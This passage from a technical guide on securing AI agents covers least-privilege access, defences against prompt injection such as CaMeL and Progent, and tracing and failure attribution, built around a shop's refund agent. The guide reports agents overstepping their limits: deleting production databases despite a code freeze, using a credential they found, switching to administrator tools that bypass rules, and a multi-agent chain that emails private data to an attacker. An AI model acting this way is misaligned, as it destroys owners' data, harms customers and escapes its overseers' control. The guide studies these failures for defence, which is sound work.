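A narrower credential is the only change that would probably have prevented all four incidents. At Replit, this would have required separate databases, because the agent needed to change the database it was building with. These cases can't show that broad access is the most common cause of agent failures, because all four were chosen for involving agents with broad access.

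Instructions were a poor substitute for restrictions. Lemkin's freeze was text in the model's context, and so were the rules against destructive commands that Crane says PocketOS and Cursor had given their agent. The PocketOS agent also shows that a developer can't judge an agent's access by the credentials it was meant to have, because an agent that can read files and run arbitrary commands can use any credential it finds. The refund agent can't do either, so it can act only through its five functions and the credentials the harness attaches to them.

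Backups can help undo a deletion that nobody foresaw, though they can't prevent it. In November 2026, Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that the files could be recovered only because Dropbox kept earlier versions that Claude couldn't reach. A backup that the agent can delete with its own credential offers much less protection.

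### Why incident collections can't give a failure rate

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera, a security vendor, sells products for controlling agents, so it benefits if the problem looks large. The collection is useful for finding first-hand accounts, but no such list can show how often agents fail.

Suppose agents complete N runs, a share p of them cause serious damage, and a share r of those damaging runs become public. The expected number of public cases is

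public cases = N × p × r

Calculating a failure rate from the 188 collected cases requires the total number of runs and the share of failures that became public. If the cases came from a million runs and every failure became public, one run in about 5,300 caused damage. If they came from a billion runs, the rate was about one in 5.3 million. If only 1% of failures became public, both rates would be 100 times higher. Nobody has counted the uneventful runs across all companies, and companies have little reason to publicise failures that their customers didn't notice.

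The share that becomes public also depends on the kind of failure. Reporters are drawn to an agent that deletes a database in nine seconds and then writes a confession, but not to a refund agent that occasionally pays €40 to the wrong customer, even if such errors cost more in total. Collections therefore can't show which kinds of failure are most common either. The AI Incident Database adds to this selection because it requires a report from outside the database before a new incident can have its own entry.

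The agents in the Replit, PocketOS and Supabase cases ran on Claude models, but we don't know how many people used each model for similar work, so we can't tell whether Claude is more likely to delete a database or just more widely used. Amazon said in its defence that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it also gave no error rates for work with and without them.

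Individual records can also be wrong or out of date. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists a "30-hour outage" and "significant data loss". Crane's 30 hours were the time since the deletion, during which Railway hadn't said whether it could recover the data. PocketOS was already running again on its old backup, and Railway later recovered the rest. The record of the Opus 5 case lists three reports, but one is the developer's own post and the other two describe the same event, so they aren't three independent accounts. One report also dates the incident to early August, although Antipov had written about it on 30 July.

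The shop can calculate its own agent's failure rate because it can count every run. It also has to check a random sample of the refunds nobody complained about, since a customer who gets €40 by mistake may not report it.

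## Granting only the access a task needs

The agents that wiped databases in 2025 and 2026 all had credentials that allowed them to do it. To prevent such losses, a designer has to decide what access a task needs and enforce that decision in software the model can't override.

### Why an instruction can't limit access

The shop could add a line of code to `issue_refund` that rejects items that cost more than €100, which would enforce the limit regardless of what the model requests. If the limit were only written in the prompt, the model could break it, as Replit's agent broke the code freeze.

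Microsoft's guidance on access for agents lists relying on prompts as a common mistake, because it leaves agents open to prompt injection and lets their work drift beyond its intended purpose. OpenAI's enterprise guidance recommends controls that still work when agents are "mistaken or misaligned", which includes errors that no attacker caused. Instructions still help, because a model that has the rules in its context should make fewer calls that the code must reject.

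In security, a program is a *confused deputy* if someone without authority can get it to use its own authority on their behalf. The refund agent would be one if a hidden instruction in a stranger's email led it to refund order 5190. To prevent this, code has to check whether the person the agent is acting for is entitled to the refund, as `issue_refund` already does by comparing the order with the sender. A stronger password wouldn't help, because the agent's credential is genuine.

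### Whose rights the agent uses

An agent can act with its user's rights or with its own identity. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* recommends the user's rights for phone apps, so that the model can't do anything the user couldn't. This suits an assistant that works on one person's files. But people often have far more access than a single task needs. This was true of the engineer whose permissions Kiro used. An attacker can also send an email that leads an assistant to use its owner's rights against the owner.

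Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own identity, with a named owner and a written purpose. The operator can then give the agent fewer rights than any employee has, and can revoke its credentials without locking anyone out. But one agent may serve people with different rights. If a staff assistant can read every salary file because managers need them, a junior employee may be able to find out a colleague's salary by asking the assistant.

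The two approaches can work together. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* puts broad limits on the role the agent's software runs under, limits for a single operation on the credentials for that call, and the user's own limits at the resource. An action then goes through only if all three allow it:

allowed actions = A(agent) ∩ A(task) ∩ A(user)

Customers who email the shop have no access to its systems, so the refund agent has no user whose rights it could inherit. It needs its own identity, and code has to work out the last term from the sender's address and the order record.

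### What counts as the least access

Granting too little access is also a failure. *Visual Authority Drift* (2026) sorts authorisation decisions into minimum, broad and deny, and counts refusing necessary access as a violation of least privilege, even though it grants fewer permissions.

The minimum also depends on how finely the designer can divide access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the rule at five levels: which tools the agent has, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, which arguments it may use, how much data comes back, and what a sub-agent receives. Permission to call `issue_refund` is too broad if it covers every order. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) similarly criticizes OAuth, the standard that lets an app use someone's account without their password. An OAuth permission covers a type of operation, such as starting a transfer, rather than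 only the particular transfer the user asked for.

An agent may also need some access for only part of a run. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes access that an agent never needed from access that it keeps after it no longer needs it. For example, the refund agent needs `find_order` early in a run, but not once it has paid the refund and only has to write the reply.

A task may have more than one minimal permission. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that two permissions can both be sufficient and minimal when neither includes the other. To check whether a lamp arrived, for example, the shop could let the agent read either the courier's records or the delivery field of its own orders. The designer has to choose between them by considering what else each would reveal.

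### How often models choose a stronger tool than they need

Broad access would matter less if models reliably chose the weakest tool that could do the job. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this, using ToolPrivBench, a benchmark they published in June. Each of its 544 scenarios has a task and six tools. Three tools have ordinary permissions, and three have broader ones, such as administrator rights or a way around validation. Two AI judges and human reviewers checked that every tool could complete the task on its own.

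The first call to each weaker tool returned a temporary error unrelated to permissions, and a second call worked. The stronger tools always worked on the first call. The agent had five turns, and a scenario counted against it if it used a stronger tool before trying all three weaker ones.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios, with Qwen3-8B the highest at 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. GPT-5.2 made 53 unnecessary choices of a stronger tool, five on the first call, 13 after one weaker tool had failed and 35 after two had failed. In one example, Qwen3-4B had to enrol a student in a biology course. The normal enrolment tool was briefly unavailable and returned an error message with advice to retry, but the model switched to an administrator's tool that bypassed the enrolment rules.

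Ordinary safety training didn't reliably reduce unnecessary privilege. Training Ministral-8B to refuse harmful requests cut its score for harmful behaviour from 67.4% to 10.5%, but lowered its rate of unnecessary privilege only from 68.8% to 62.5%. The same training raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 50.4% to 60.7%. A request to enrol a student is harmless, so teaching a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't teach it to use less access for that task.

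Yang and colleagues then trained three small models for this problem. The models first learned from 1,994 worked examples that compared the tools' permissions, then practised in simulated tasks that rewarded finishing with weaker tools and penalised switching too early. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. Qwen3-4B ended at 39.7% and its reasoning version at 18.9%. The models kept at least 95.8% of their scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and tool use.

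The practice tasks had the same pattern of failures as the benchmark, so the models may partly have learned that a second call works. Even the best of them used a stronger tool than necessary in almost one in five scenarios. The benchmark's default prompt also gave models no reason to prefer weaker tools, so its results reflect what they do by default rather than what they can do when told to.

### Labelling tools by privilege

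Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tried a simpler remedy on the same 544 scenarios in October. They added a label such as "administer, cost 9/10" to each tool's description. They also tested an instruction to use minimal permissions and to retry at the same privilege level first. Eight models each ran under five conditions: no help, the labels, the instruction, both together, and irrelevant labels about response time as a control.

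The first four columns of figures give the share of scenarios in which the model used a stronger tool too early. The last two give the share it completed without a stronger tool.

| Model | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both | Completed safely, no help | Completed safely, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 40.6% | 29.8% | 16.2% | 6.4% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
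| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

The irrelevant labels didn't significantly reduce early use of stronger tools in any model and increased it in two, so the reduction came from the information about privilege. But privilege labels alone often only delayed the switch to a stronger tool. When Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article without labels or the instruction, it tried one weaker tool and then used a stronger one. With labels, it tried all three weaker tools before using the same stronger one, which no longer counted as too early. With labels and the instruction, it called the first tool again, and the call worked.

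Claude, by contrast, had a low rate of safe completion because it usually tried each weaker tool once, then stopped and reported the failures. That is acceptable for an agent with staff who can take over, though the benchmark counts the task as unfinished. GPT-5.2 and Claude also completed more tasks safely with the instruction alone (68.9% and 30.0%) than with both.

This study also provides the clearest evidence that tool failures cause models to use stronger tools. When no tool failed, Qwen3-8B used a stronger tool in 8.1% of scenarios. The harness can therefore remove much of the cause by retrying temporary errors itself, as the refund agent's harness already does for lookups.

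Even with both kinds of help, Qwen3.5-397B used a stronger tool at least once in 39% of scenarios. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels can supplement enforcement but not replace it. They ran each condition only once, and their labels separated weak tools from strong ones more clearly than real labels may. The simplest remedy is to leave out the stronger tool when a weaker one is enough.

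### Enforcing limits outside the model

A narrow tool limits the model's access because its code allows only specific actions. Android Developers prefers a tool that reads one type of setting over one that can run any shell command. `issue_refund` is narrow because the model can't enter an amount or a bank account.

Read-only access is a sensible default, but it tends to expand. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad reader role and later wants the agent to fix the problems it finds. The team then grants more write access than intended and rarely revisits the decision. Microsoft recommends separate roles or tools for reading and writing, with extra approval for deletions, exports and changes to permissions.

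Short-lived credentials limit how long a mistake or theft can do harm. AWS recommends credentials that last 15 to 60 minutes and cover only the current task. It also recommends a permission boundary, which limits a role's permissions even if someone later gives the role a broader policy. A deletion that takes nine seconds can still happen before a 15-minute credential expires.

A policy check examines each call and its arguments before the call runs. Microsoft recommends that every service that receives a call check the permissions again instead of relying on the orchestrator. Otherwise, an attacker needs to find only one service that relies on an earlier check.

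Isolation keeps the agent's process away from files and credentials it doesn't need. Noyan argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent can't misuse a credential that isn't in its context, however it reasons. The PocketOS agent found a token in files it could search. Sophos reports that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, can run each session's tool calls in a separate container, which its documentation describes as "not a perfect security boundary". A container also doesn't limit what an agent can do with a credential that the operator deliberately gives it.

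### Three systems and what they cost

Sometimes the access a task needs becomes clear only during the task, so a fixed list of permissions may block legitimate work. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a policy that changes during a run. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. A language model writes an initial policy that allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes allowing the agent to read email and post to Slack.

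A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the old policy P with the new policy P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the system automatically accepts an update when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other update needs approval. To follow an instruction in a message to forward the inbox to a stranger, the agent would need permission to send email. Adding that permission would expand the policy, so the solver would detect the change even if the language model treats the instruction as legitimate.

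Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark of 97 tasks and 629 attack cases, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark. The agents still completed about as many legitimate tasks as they did without it. These tests used GPT-4o and approved every expansion automatically, so the figures mostly measure how well GPT-4o wrote policies, not how well the approval rule works. When a person reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval.

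*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent can't stop attacks that change only the agent's text, because it checks only tool calls. An agent that lies to a customer in an email the policy allows would pass every check. The paper also notes that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates the policy instead of having a model write it. It builds a hierarchy from a service's OAuth permissions, finds the smallest set that covers the agent's plan, and asks the user to approve any new permissions. This adds 1 to 7% to the running time. Zhu and colleagues also used the method to identify six real connectors that had more access than they needed. When they asked commercial language models to choose the smallest set, the models were right only 70 to 83% of the time.

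In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation at rates from 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user. It can't stop a harmful call that an existing permission covers. For example, if the user lets the agent send email, an injected instruction can still determine the recipient.

In CaMeL, one model reads only the user's request and writes a program that determines which tool calls are possible. A second model reads emails and documents but can't call tools. Text in an email can affect which planned branch the program takes, but it can't add a step.

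Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested CaMeL in October with five models in multi-agent systems (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). Using CaMeL in every agent cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. On a separate benchmark of 112 industrial tasks, it lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One reason is that the planning model has to write its program before it has any results.

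The newest models gain less security from CaMeL on this test. Without it, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, but only 1.5% against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the GPT-5.5 result may only reflect the attacks in the benchmark, since in a large study, attackers who adapted their methods succeeded against every leading model. A designer therefore has to weigh a definite loss of usefulness against protection from attacks that a benchmark may not include.

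Other researchers deliberately make the same trade-off. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a 2025 paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues whose design patterns make agents more resistant to injection but unable to solve arbitrary tasks. That may be a small loss for a narrow job. If the shop used the fixed workflow for refunds, an email could supply a false order number but couldn't add a step, and the shop wouldn't need CaMeL to guarantee that.

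### Private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out

Some permissions are dangerous mainly in combination. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. An attacker could email an agent that has all three and ask it to reply with another customer's address. The theft fails if any one of the three is missing.

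Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea, as Willison notes in a passage that Feedbagel's *New Research Papers Address LLM Security and Prompt Injection Vulnerabilities* quotes. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives the rule's wording. Until research can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
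- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

The third property is broader than Willison's because it includes actions such as modifying files and making purchases. If a task needs all three properties, samsen-knowledge's *Agents Rule of Two* requires a person to approve the agent's actions.

Conffab's diagram labels every combination of two properties "Safe", but some of these combinations can still cause harm. An agent with private data and the power to change it can delete a database without any attacker, as the Replit agent did. An agent that reads strangers' emails and issues refunds could be tricked into refunding an attacker even if it couldn't read any private data. Applying the limit only within a single session also leaves a gap, because an agent with memory can save an attacker's text in one session and act on it in a later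 one.

The rule also doesn't account for degrees of access. A `send_reply` tool that can email anyone has the third property, and so does one that can email only the customer who placed the order, even though the second is much less useful for stealing data.

The refund agent has all three properties, so Meta's rule would require staff to approve its work. The shop can reasonably make an exception for small refunds if code restricts whose data the agent can read, where its emails go and how much it can pay. Without such limits, it is better to follow the rule, because nobody can say how bad the worst result would be.

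### Harmless permissions that combine across agents

Suppose the shop splits the work to comply with the rule. An intake agent reads emails and writes case notes but can't issue refunds. A payment agent reads the notes and issues refunds but never reads an email. Each agent looks acceptable when reviewed separately, but an attacker's instruction in an email can still reach the payment agent through the case notes.

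Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents that each ran CaMeL. The user asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. A database entry contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator both treated the entry as untrusted data, but the orchestrator put the summary into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it sent the Slack message and also emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

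The researchers fixed this with two channels between agents, one for trusted instructions and one for data that the receiving agent's planner can't read. After that, no attack in their benchmark succeeded, but task success fell by a further 3.2 points on average. The shop could apply the same idea by passing only fixed fields between its agents instead of free-text notes.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, offers a way to search for such paths before deployment. Let A(U) be the actions that agent U may take. Parisel draws an arrow from U to V if U can write something that V reads, or if they can exchange messages, and if the actions they could combine are far enough apart in the organisation to pass a threshold. The agent's effective reach is then

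E(U) = A(U) ∪ the actions of every agent that U can reach along the arrows

If the connection between intake and payment passes the threshold, the intake agent's reach includes `issue_refund`, even though it has no payment credential. Parisel also counts the power to approve, because an agent that approves other agents' refunds can cause a payment without access to any money. The map shows the worst case, since an arrow doesn't prove that an attack would work. Parisel illustrates the theory with an invented example but gives no measurements, and someone still has to choose the threshold.

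A simpler precaution is to set one limit on permissions for the whole task. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding system that sets this limit before the agent reads any files or tool output. Sub-agents can't receive permissions beyond the limit, but the limit doesn't prevent misuse of the permissions it allows.

### Permissions for the refund agent

The shop can now write a permission table for the five tools. The limits in the table are invented, and a real shop would base its limits on its own records.

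| Tool | What its credential allows | What code checks on every call |
|---|---|---|
| `read_email` | Reading the support inbox | The message is the one that started the run |
| `find_order` | Reading orders, with no right to change them | The order belongs to the sender; the result leaves out the home address |
| `issue_refund` | Sending a request to the shop's refund service | The order belongs to the sender, delivery was at most 30 days ago, nobody has refunded the item, and the payment is within the limits |
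| `send_reply` | Sending email from the support address | The recipient is the address on the order; one email per run |
| `hand_to_staff` | Adding a case to the queue | Nothing, so that the agent can always stop |

Each tool has its own credential, which lasts 15 minutes. The refund service is a small program that holds the payment credential, so neither the model nor the harness ever has it. This matters because that credential may also allow changes to orders.

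The refund service enforces three limits: €100 per refund, 12 refunds an hour and €500 an hour in total. If R is the largest refund, N the number allowed per hour and H the hourly total, the most that the agent can pay out in an hour is

largest loss = min(N × R, H) = min(12 × €100, €500) = €500

This holds only if the code counts payments correctly. If the total resets at each full hour, the agent could pay €500 at 9:59 and another €500 at 10:01, so the service should add up payments from the last 60 minutes. It should reserve the amount before it pays, or two simultaneous runs could both pass the check. A payment that times out should count as paid until the service confirms that it failed, and retries with the same idempotency key should count as one payment.

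An hourly limit also isn't enough when nobody is watching. If staff leave at 17:00 and return at 9:00, the agent could lose €8,000 overnight. A daily limit, also measured over a moving window, could cap that loss at €1,500.

The limits cover only refunds. The agent could still promise a customer a replacement that the shop doesn't owe, or write something offensive. But it could hardly leak one customer's order to another. If a thief forges a customer's address, `find_order` may return that customer's order, but the reply goes to the real customer.

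### Legitimate work that the limits block

Every limit also stops some honest customers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users as well as the attacks a system prevents. The shop can do part of this before launch by running the checks on 1,000 old refunds that staff approved. Suppose it gets these results, with no case blocked by more than one rule:

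| Rule | Legitimate refunds blocked | What could happen without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| At most €100 per refund | 40 | One mistake could cost as much as the shop's most expensive product |
| Email comes from the address on the order | 60 | Anyone who knows an order number could trigger a refund to the customer's card |
| At most €500 an hour | 15 | Losses could continue until someone noticed |

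Staff would have to handle 115 cases for every 1,000 refunds, which is just under ten hours of work at five minutes each. The hourly limit blocks few refunds, but it tends to block several at once, for instance when a courier drops a pallet of lamps and 30 customers write in on the same morning. Those customers still get their money, but they wait longer for it.

The rule about the sender's address blocks the most people, and breaking it would do the least damage. The shop could also accept emails that give both the order number and the delivery postcode. If this lets through 45 of the 60 customers, it saves almost four hours of work. Someone who knew both details could trigger an undeserved refund, but the money would go to the real customer's card and would still count towards the hourly limit. Raising the €100 limit to €400 might save a similar amount of work, but it would quadruple the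 cost of a single mistake.

The harness should also distinguish a refusal from a temporary error. A model that receives "request failed" may look for another way to do the same thing, as many models did in ToolPrivBench. If the message instead explains that the refund is over the limit and staff must decide, the model can refer the request to them.

When a limit blocks a case, AWS advises finding out whether the blocked action was legitimate before widening the agent's access, because permissions granted without this check accumulate and nobody revokes them. It also recommends comparing permissions with actual use every quarter. If the refund agent hasn't used a permission in that time, the shop can remove it and let staff handle the rare case that requires it.

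## Recording and tracing what the agent did

Limits on access cap the cost of a wrong refund. To find out why the agent issued the refund, the shop also needs a trace of the run and a way to test which part caused the mistake.

### Why agent faults are hard to find

A developer can often reproduce a bug in ordinary software by repeating the user's steps. But an agent that mishandled an email may handle the same email correctly the second time. Comparing the failed run with a successful one may not help either, because a task can have many valid solutions and the model's choices vary from run to run, as Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *ReCast*.

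An early mistake can also look reasonable until its effects appear several steps later. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes runs of dozens or hundreds of steps in which a single early decision causes the failure. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites an experiment in which coding agents worked through several bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each repair started from a correct copy of the code, but only 36.5% when it started from the code left by earlier repairs.

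*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that interactions between components can cause accidents even when each one works as designed. For example, `read_email` might convert a formatted email to plain text, as its developer intended, and the model might respond sensibly to that text. The response could still be wrong because the lost formatting affected the email's meaning.

### What a trace has to contain

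A person reading a trace should be able to tell which step went wrong, what information the model had at that point and under whose authority it acted. This requires more than a list of the agent's messages:

| What to record | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model, prompts, tools and harness | Whether an update changed the agent's behaviour |
| The full context of each model call | What the model had in front of it when it chose |
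| Each tool call's arguments, result, status and time | Whether the request or the result was wrong |
| Memory entries read and written, with the store's version | Whether stored information affected the decision |
| Messages between agents, as sent and as received | Whether a handoff lost or changed a detail |
| The results of checks in code | Which rules allowed or blocked the action |
| Approvals, with the approver's name and what the approver saw | Whether a person agreed to this particular action |
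| An identifier for the credential, and the customer the agent acted for | Whose authority the agent used |

The trace should never contain the credential, because anyone who can read the trace could then use it. The harness should write the trace, because the model might leave things out, and the agent should have no permission to change it. Nowaczyk recommends storing structured logs in an audit trail that nobody can alter.

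*When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) adds that faults are hard to attribute when logs record interactions but not how information flowed between them. The harness can record this flow, for instance by noting that the order number in a call to `issue_refund` came from message 77.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a complete record helps in locating the cause of a failure. The researchers collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, and experts labelled the step responsible for each failure. A language model that could search the full traces named the right step in 30% of cases. This fell to 19% without the inputs to each model call, and to 17% when the description of the system's setup was also missing. The study used models from 2025 or earlier, but newer models would also lack any information left out of the record.

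A complete trace can still be hard to read. Twelve practitioners interviewed for *XAgen* (2025) had trouble using existing logs. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) presents a coding agent's run as a conversation that developers can pause and edit. In a test with 12 participants, this debugger raised the success rate at identifying bugs from 17% to 60% and cut average frustration from 5.4 to 2.4 on a seven-point scale. Success at interpreting runs rose only slightly, from 64% to 67%.

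### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its traces consist of *spans*. Each span describes one timed operation and can contain other spans. An agent processing a refund could have one span for the whole run, with a span inside it for each model call and tool call.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* defines common names for the parts of such a record, so one monitoring program can read traces from different harnesses. The conventions cover events, metrics, model calls and agents. For example, the span for a model call takes its name from the operation and the model. According to Greptime (2026), recent versions added conventions for the Model Context Protocol, document retrieval, workflows and reasoning tokens.

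The conventions still have the status "Development", so the names they define can change. In June 2026, the project moved them to a separate repository, which had no official release as of 21 August (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). An earlier version replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and a search for the old name would miss records that use the new one. The shop can adopt the conventions now if it chooses one version, stores the version number in each trace and tests its searches before upgrading. It will also need its own fields, such as one for the version of its refund policy.

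### Balancing full records against privacy and cost

Storing the full context of every model call repeats most of the text, because each context contains the previous one. If the first context has c tokens, each later call adds k tokens and the run has n calls, the stored total is

nc + kn(n − 1)/2

Storing the first context and then only the additions takes c + k(n − 1) tokens, where c is the length of the first context, k is the number of tokens each later call adds, and n is the number of calls. If c is 5,000 and k is 1,000, a refund run with five calls takes 9,000 tokens this way, or 35,000 if the whole context is stored for every call. At about four bytes per token, storing whole contexts for 1,000 of these runs a day would fill about 50 gigabytes a year, which is cheap. But for an agent that makes 200 calls, it would take about 21 million tokens per run, roughly 100 times as many as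 storing only the additions. Storing only the additions loses nothing as long as the harness saves a complete new copy whenever it compacts the context.

Recording only a sample of runs also saves space, but a 10% sample will miss about 90% of the failures. The shop should record every run that can lead to a payment.

Privacy is a bigger problem for the shop than storage. Traces contain customers' names, addresses and complaints, and these copies remain after the shop deletes the original email or memory entry. The shop could keep full traces for 90 days and then only the decision, the amount and the version numbers. If many complaints about wrong refunds arrive later than that, 90 days is too short. Only the staff who investigate faults need access to the full text. Code should be able to find and delete one customer's data across all traces.

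Masking data in a trace can remove evidence of the agent's mistakes. If the software replaces every order number with "[number]", a developer can't see that the agent confused two orders. If it instead gives each order number its own placeholder and uses that placeholder throughout the trace, the developer can still tell the orders apart.

### Common failures in systems with several agents

The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST; Cemri et al., 2025) is a widely used list of 14 ways that agents fail when they work together. The researchers developed it from 150 traces. To check the definitions, three annotators independently labelled 15 traces and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. A language model then labelled a larger collection (1,642 traces from seven frameworks, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor*).

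| Category | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task; disobeying the assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not recognising when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting differently from the stated reasoning |
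| Verification | Stopping too early; missing or incomplete checks; incorrect checks |

System design accounts for the largest share of the labelled failures and verification for the smallest, though the shares depend on which systems the researchers chose. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that these systems shared an orchestrator and a workspace, and that some failure modes, such as repeating steps, don't arise when each agent has its own context.

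Such percentages can mislead, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp found in a collection of tests of attacks on agents. Responses from online services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but 84.6% of the labelled tasks used services to carry the attack. The 84.9% figure therefore mostly reflects how the tests were designed and is weak evidence that services are especially dangerous.

A MAST label also doesn't prove that the problem it names caused the failure. Verification problems, for instance, were common even in successful runs. Design changes improved some systems' results by 9.4% and 15.6%, which is better evidence that design matters, but the researchers didn't test the cause of each labelled failure this way. The taxonomy is most useful as a checklist for someone reading a trace.

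### How well models can name the failing step

*Who&When*, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether a language model can read the log of a failed run and name the responsible agent and step. It contains 184 failures, and the responsible step is the earliest one where a correction would have turned the failure into a success. One of the models in the original tests identified the correct agent 51% to 54% of the time, but the correct step only about 13% of the time.

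Newer models and methods do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on the benchmark's short logs, which average nine steps, and its long logs, which average 29. *FALAT* (2026) searches back through the dependencies between steps instead of asking for an answer in a single step.

| Model or method | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
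|---|---|---|---|---|
| FALAT | 68.0% | 46.0% | 73.0% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

Guessing the failing step at random would be right about 11% of the time on a log of nine steps and 3% on a log of 29. The current models do far better, but on long logs they still name the wrong step more often than the right one. The percentages from Zheng and colleagues are based on only 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so the scores of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on the long logs differ by a single log. Jin and colleagues trained a system to recognise failing steps from a language model's internal activity, and it beat the best method they compared it with by 5.7 percentage points on short logs and 9.2 on long ones.

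Some of these "wrong" answers may be defensible, because experts often disagree about which steps caused a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim et al., 2026), three experts independently labeled 289 runs and disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might blame an agent for writing code before searching the web, while another considers either order acceptable. When the researchers sampled several answers from each model, the answers and explanations matched the range of expert opinion well. The paper concludes that benchmarks with a single correct answer understate what models can do.

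Definitions of the error responsible for a failure also differ. If one agent invents a fact and the agent that should check it doesn't, *Who&When* would normally attribute the failure to the invention, because correcting it would have prevented the failure. Chen and colleagues attribute it to the missed check, because the system could still have recovered until then. A developer may need to fix both errors.

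The shop can therefore ask a model for several candidate steps and start with the ones that appear most often, but it shouldn't change the system based on one answer.

### Whether more agents make faults harder to trace

Adding agents may make faults harder to trace, because a developer has more contexts to read and more handoffs to check. Nowaczyk argues the opposite from engineering principles, saying that defects are easier to locate when components have clear responsibilities. Both arguments are plausible, and the available measurements don't show which is right.

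The most relevant comparison comes from Chen and colleagues, whose three systems included SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software. Its failures were no easier to trace:

| System | Design | Right step from the trace | Right step with reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent | One agent | 29.6% | 34.1% |
| Captain-Agent | A team assembled for each task | 30.6% | 32.9% |
| Magentic-One | An orchestrator with fixed agents | 30.8% | 33.0% |

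But SWE-Agent worked on code, while the other two mostly searched for information, and only 44 of the failures came from SWE-Agent. The number of agents could affect how hard failures are to trace, even though the scores were similar, if failures in coding tasks are harder to trace for unrelated reasons.

The timing of the error mattered much more in one of these systems, Magentic-One. The model found 8% of the failing steps that occurred in the first third of a run, 19% of those in the middle third and 52% of those in the last third. Chen and colleagues suggest that early planning errors stay hidden until a later step fails.

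Long runs may also be harder to trace, since current models do worse on the long logs in the *Who&When* benchmark than on the short ones. But length may not be the cause, because the long logs come from different systems, and *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found fairly stable accuracy across log lengths within one part of the benchmark.

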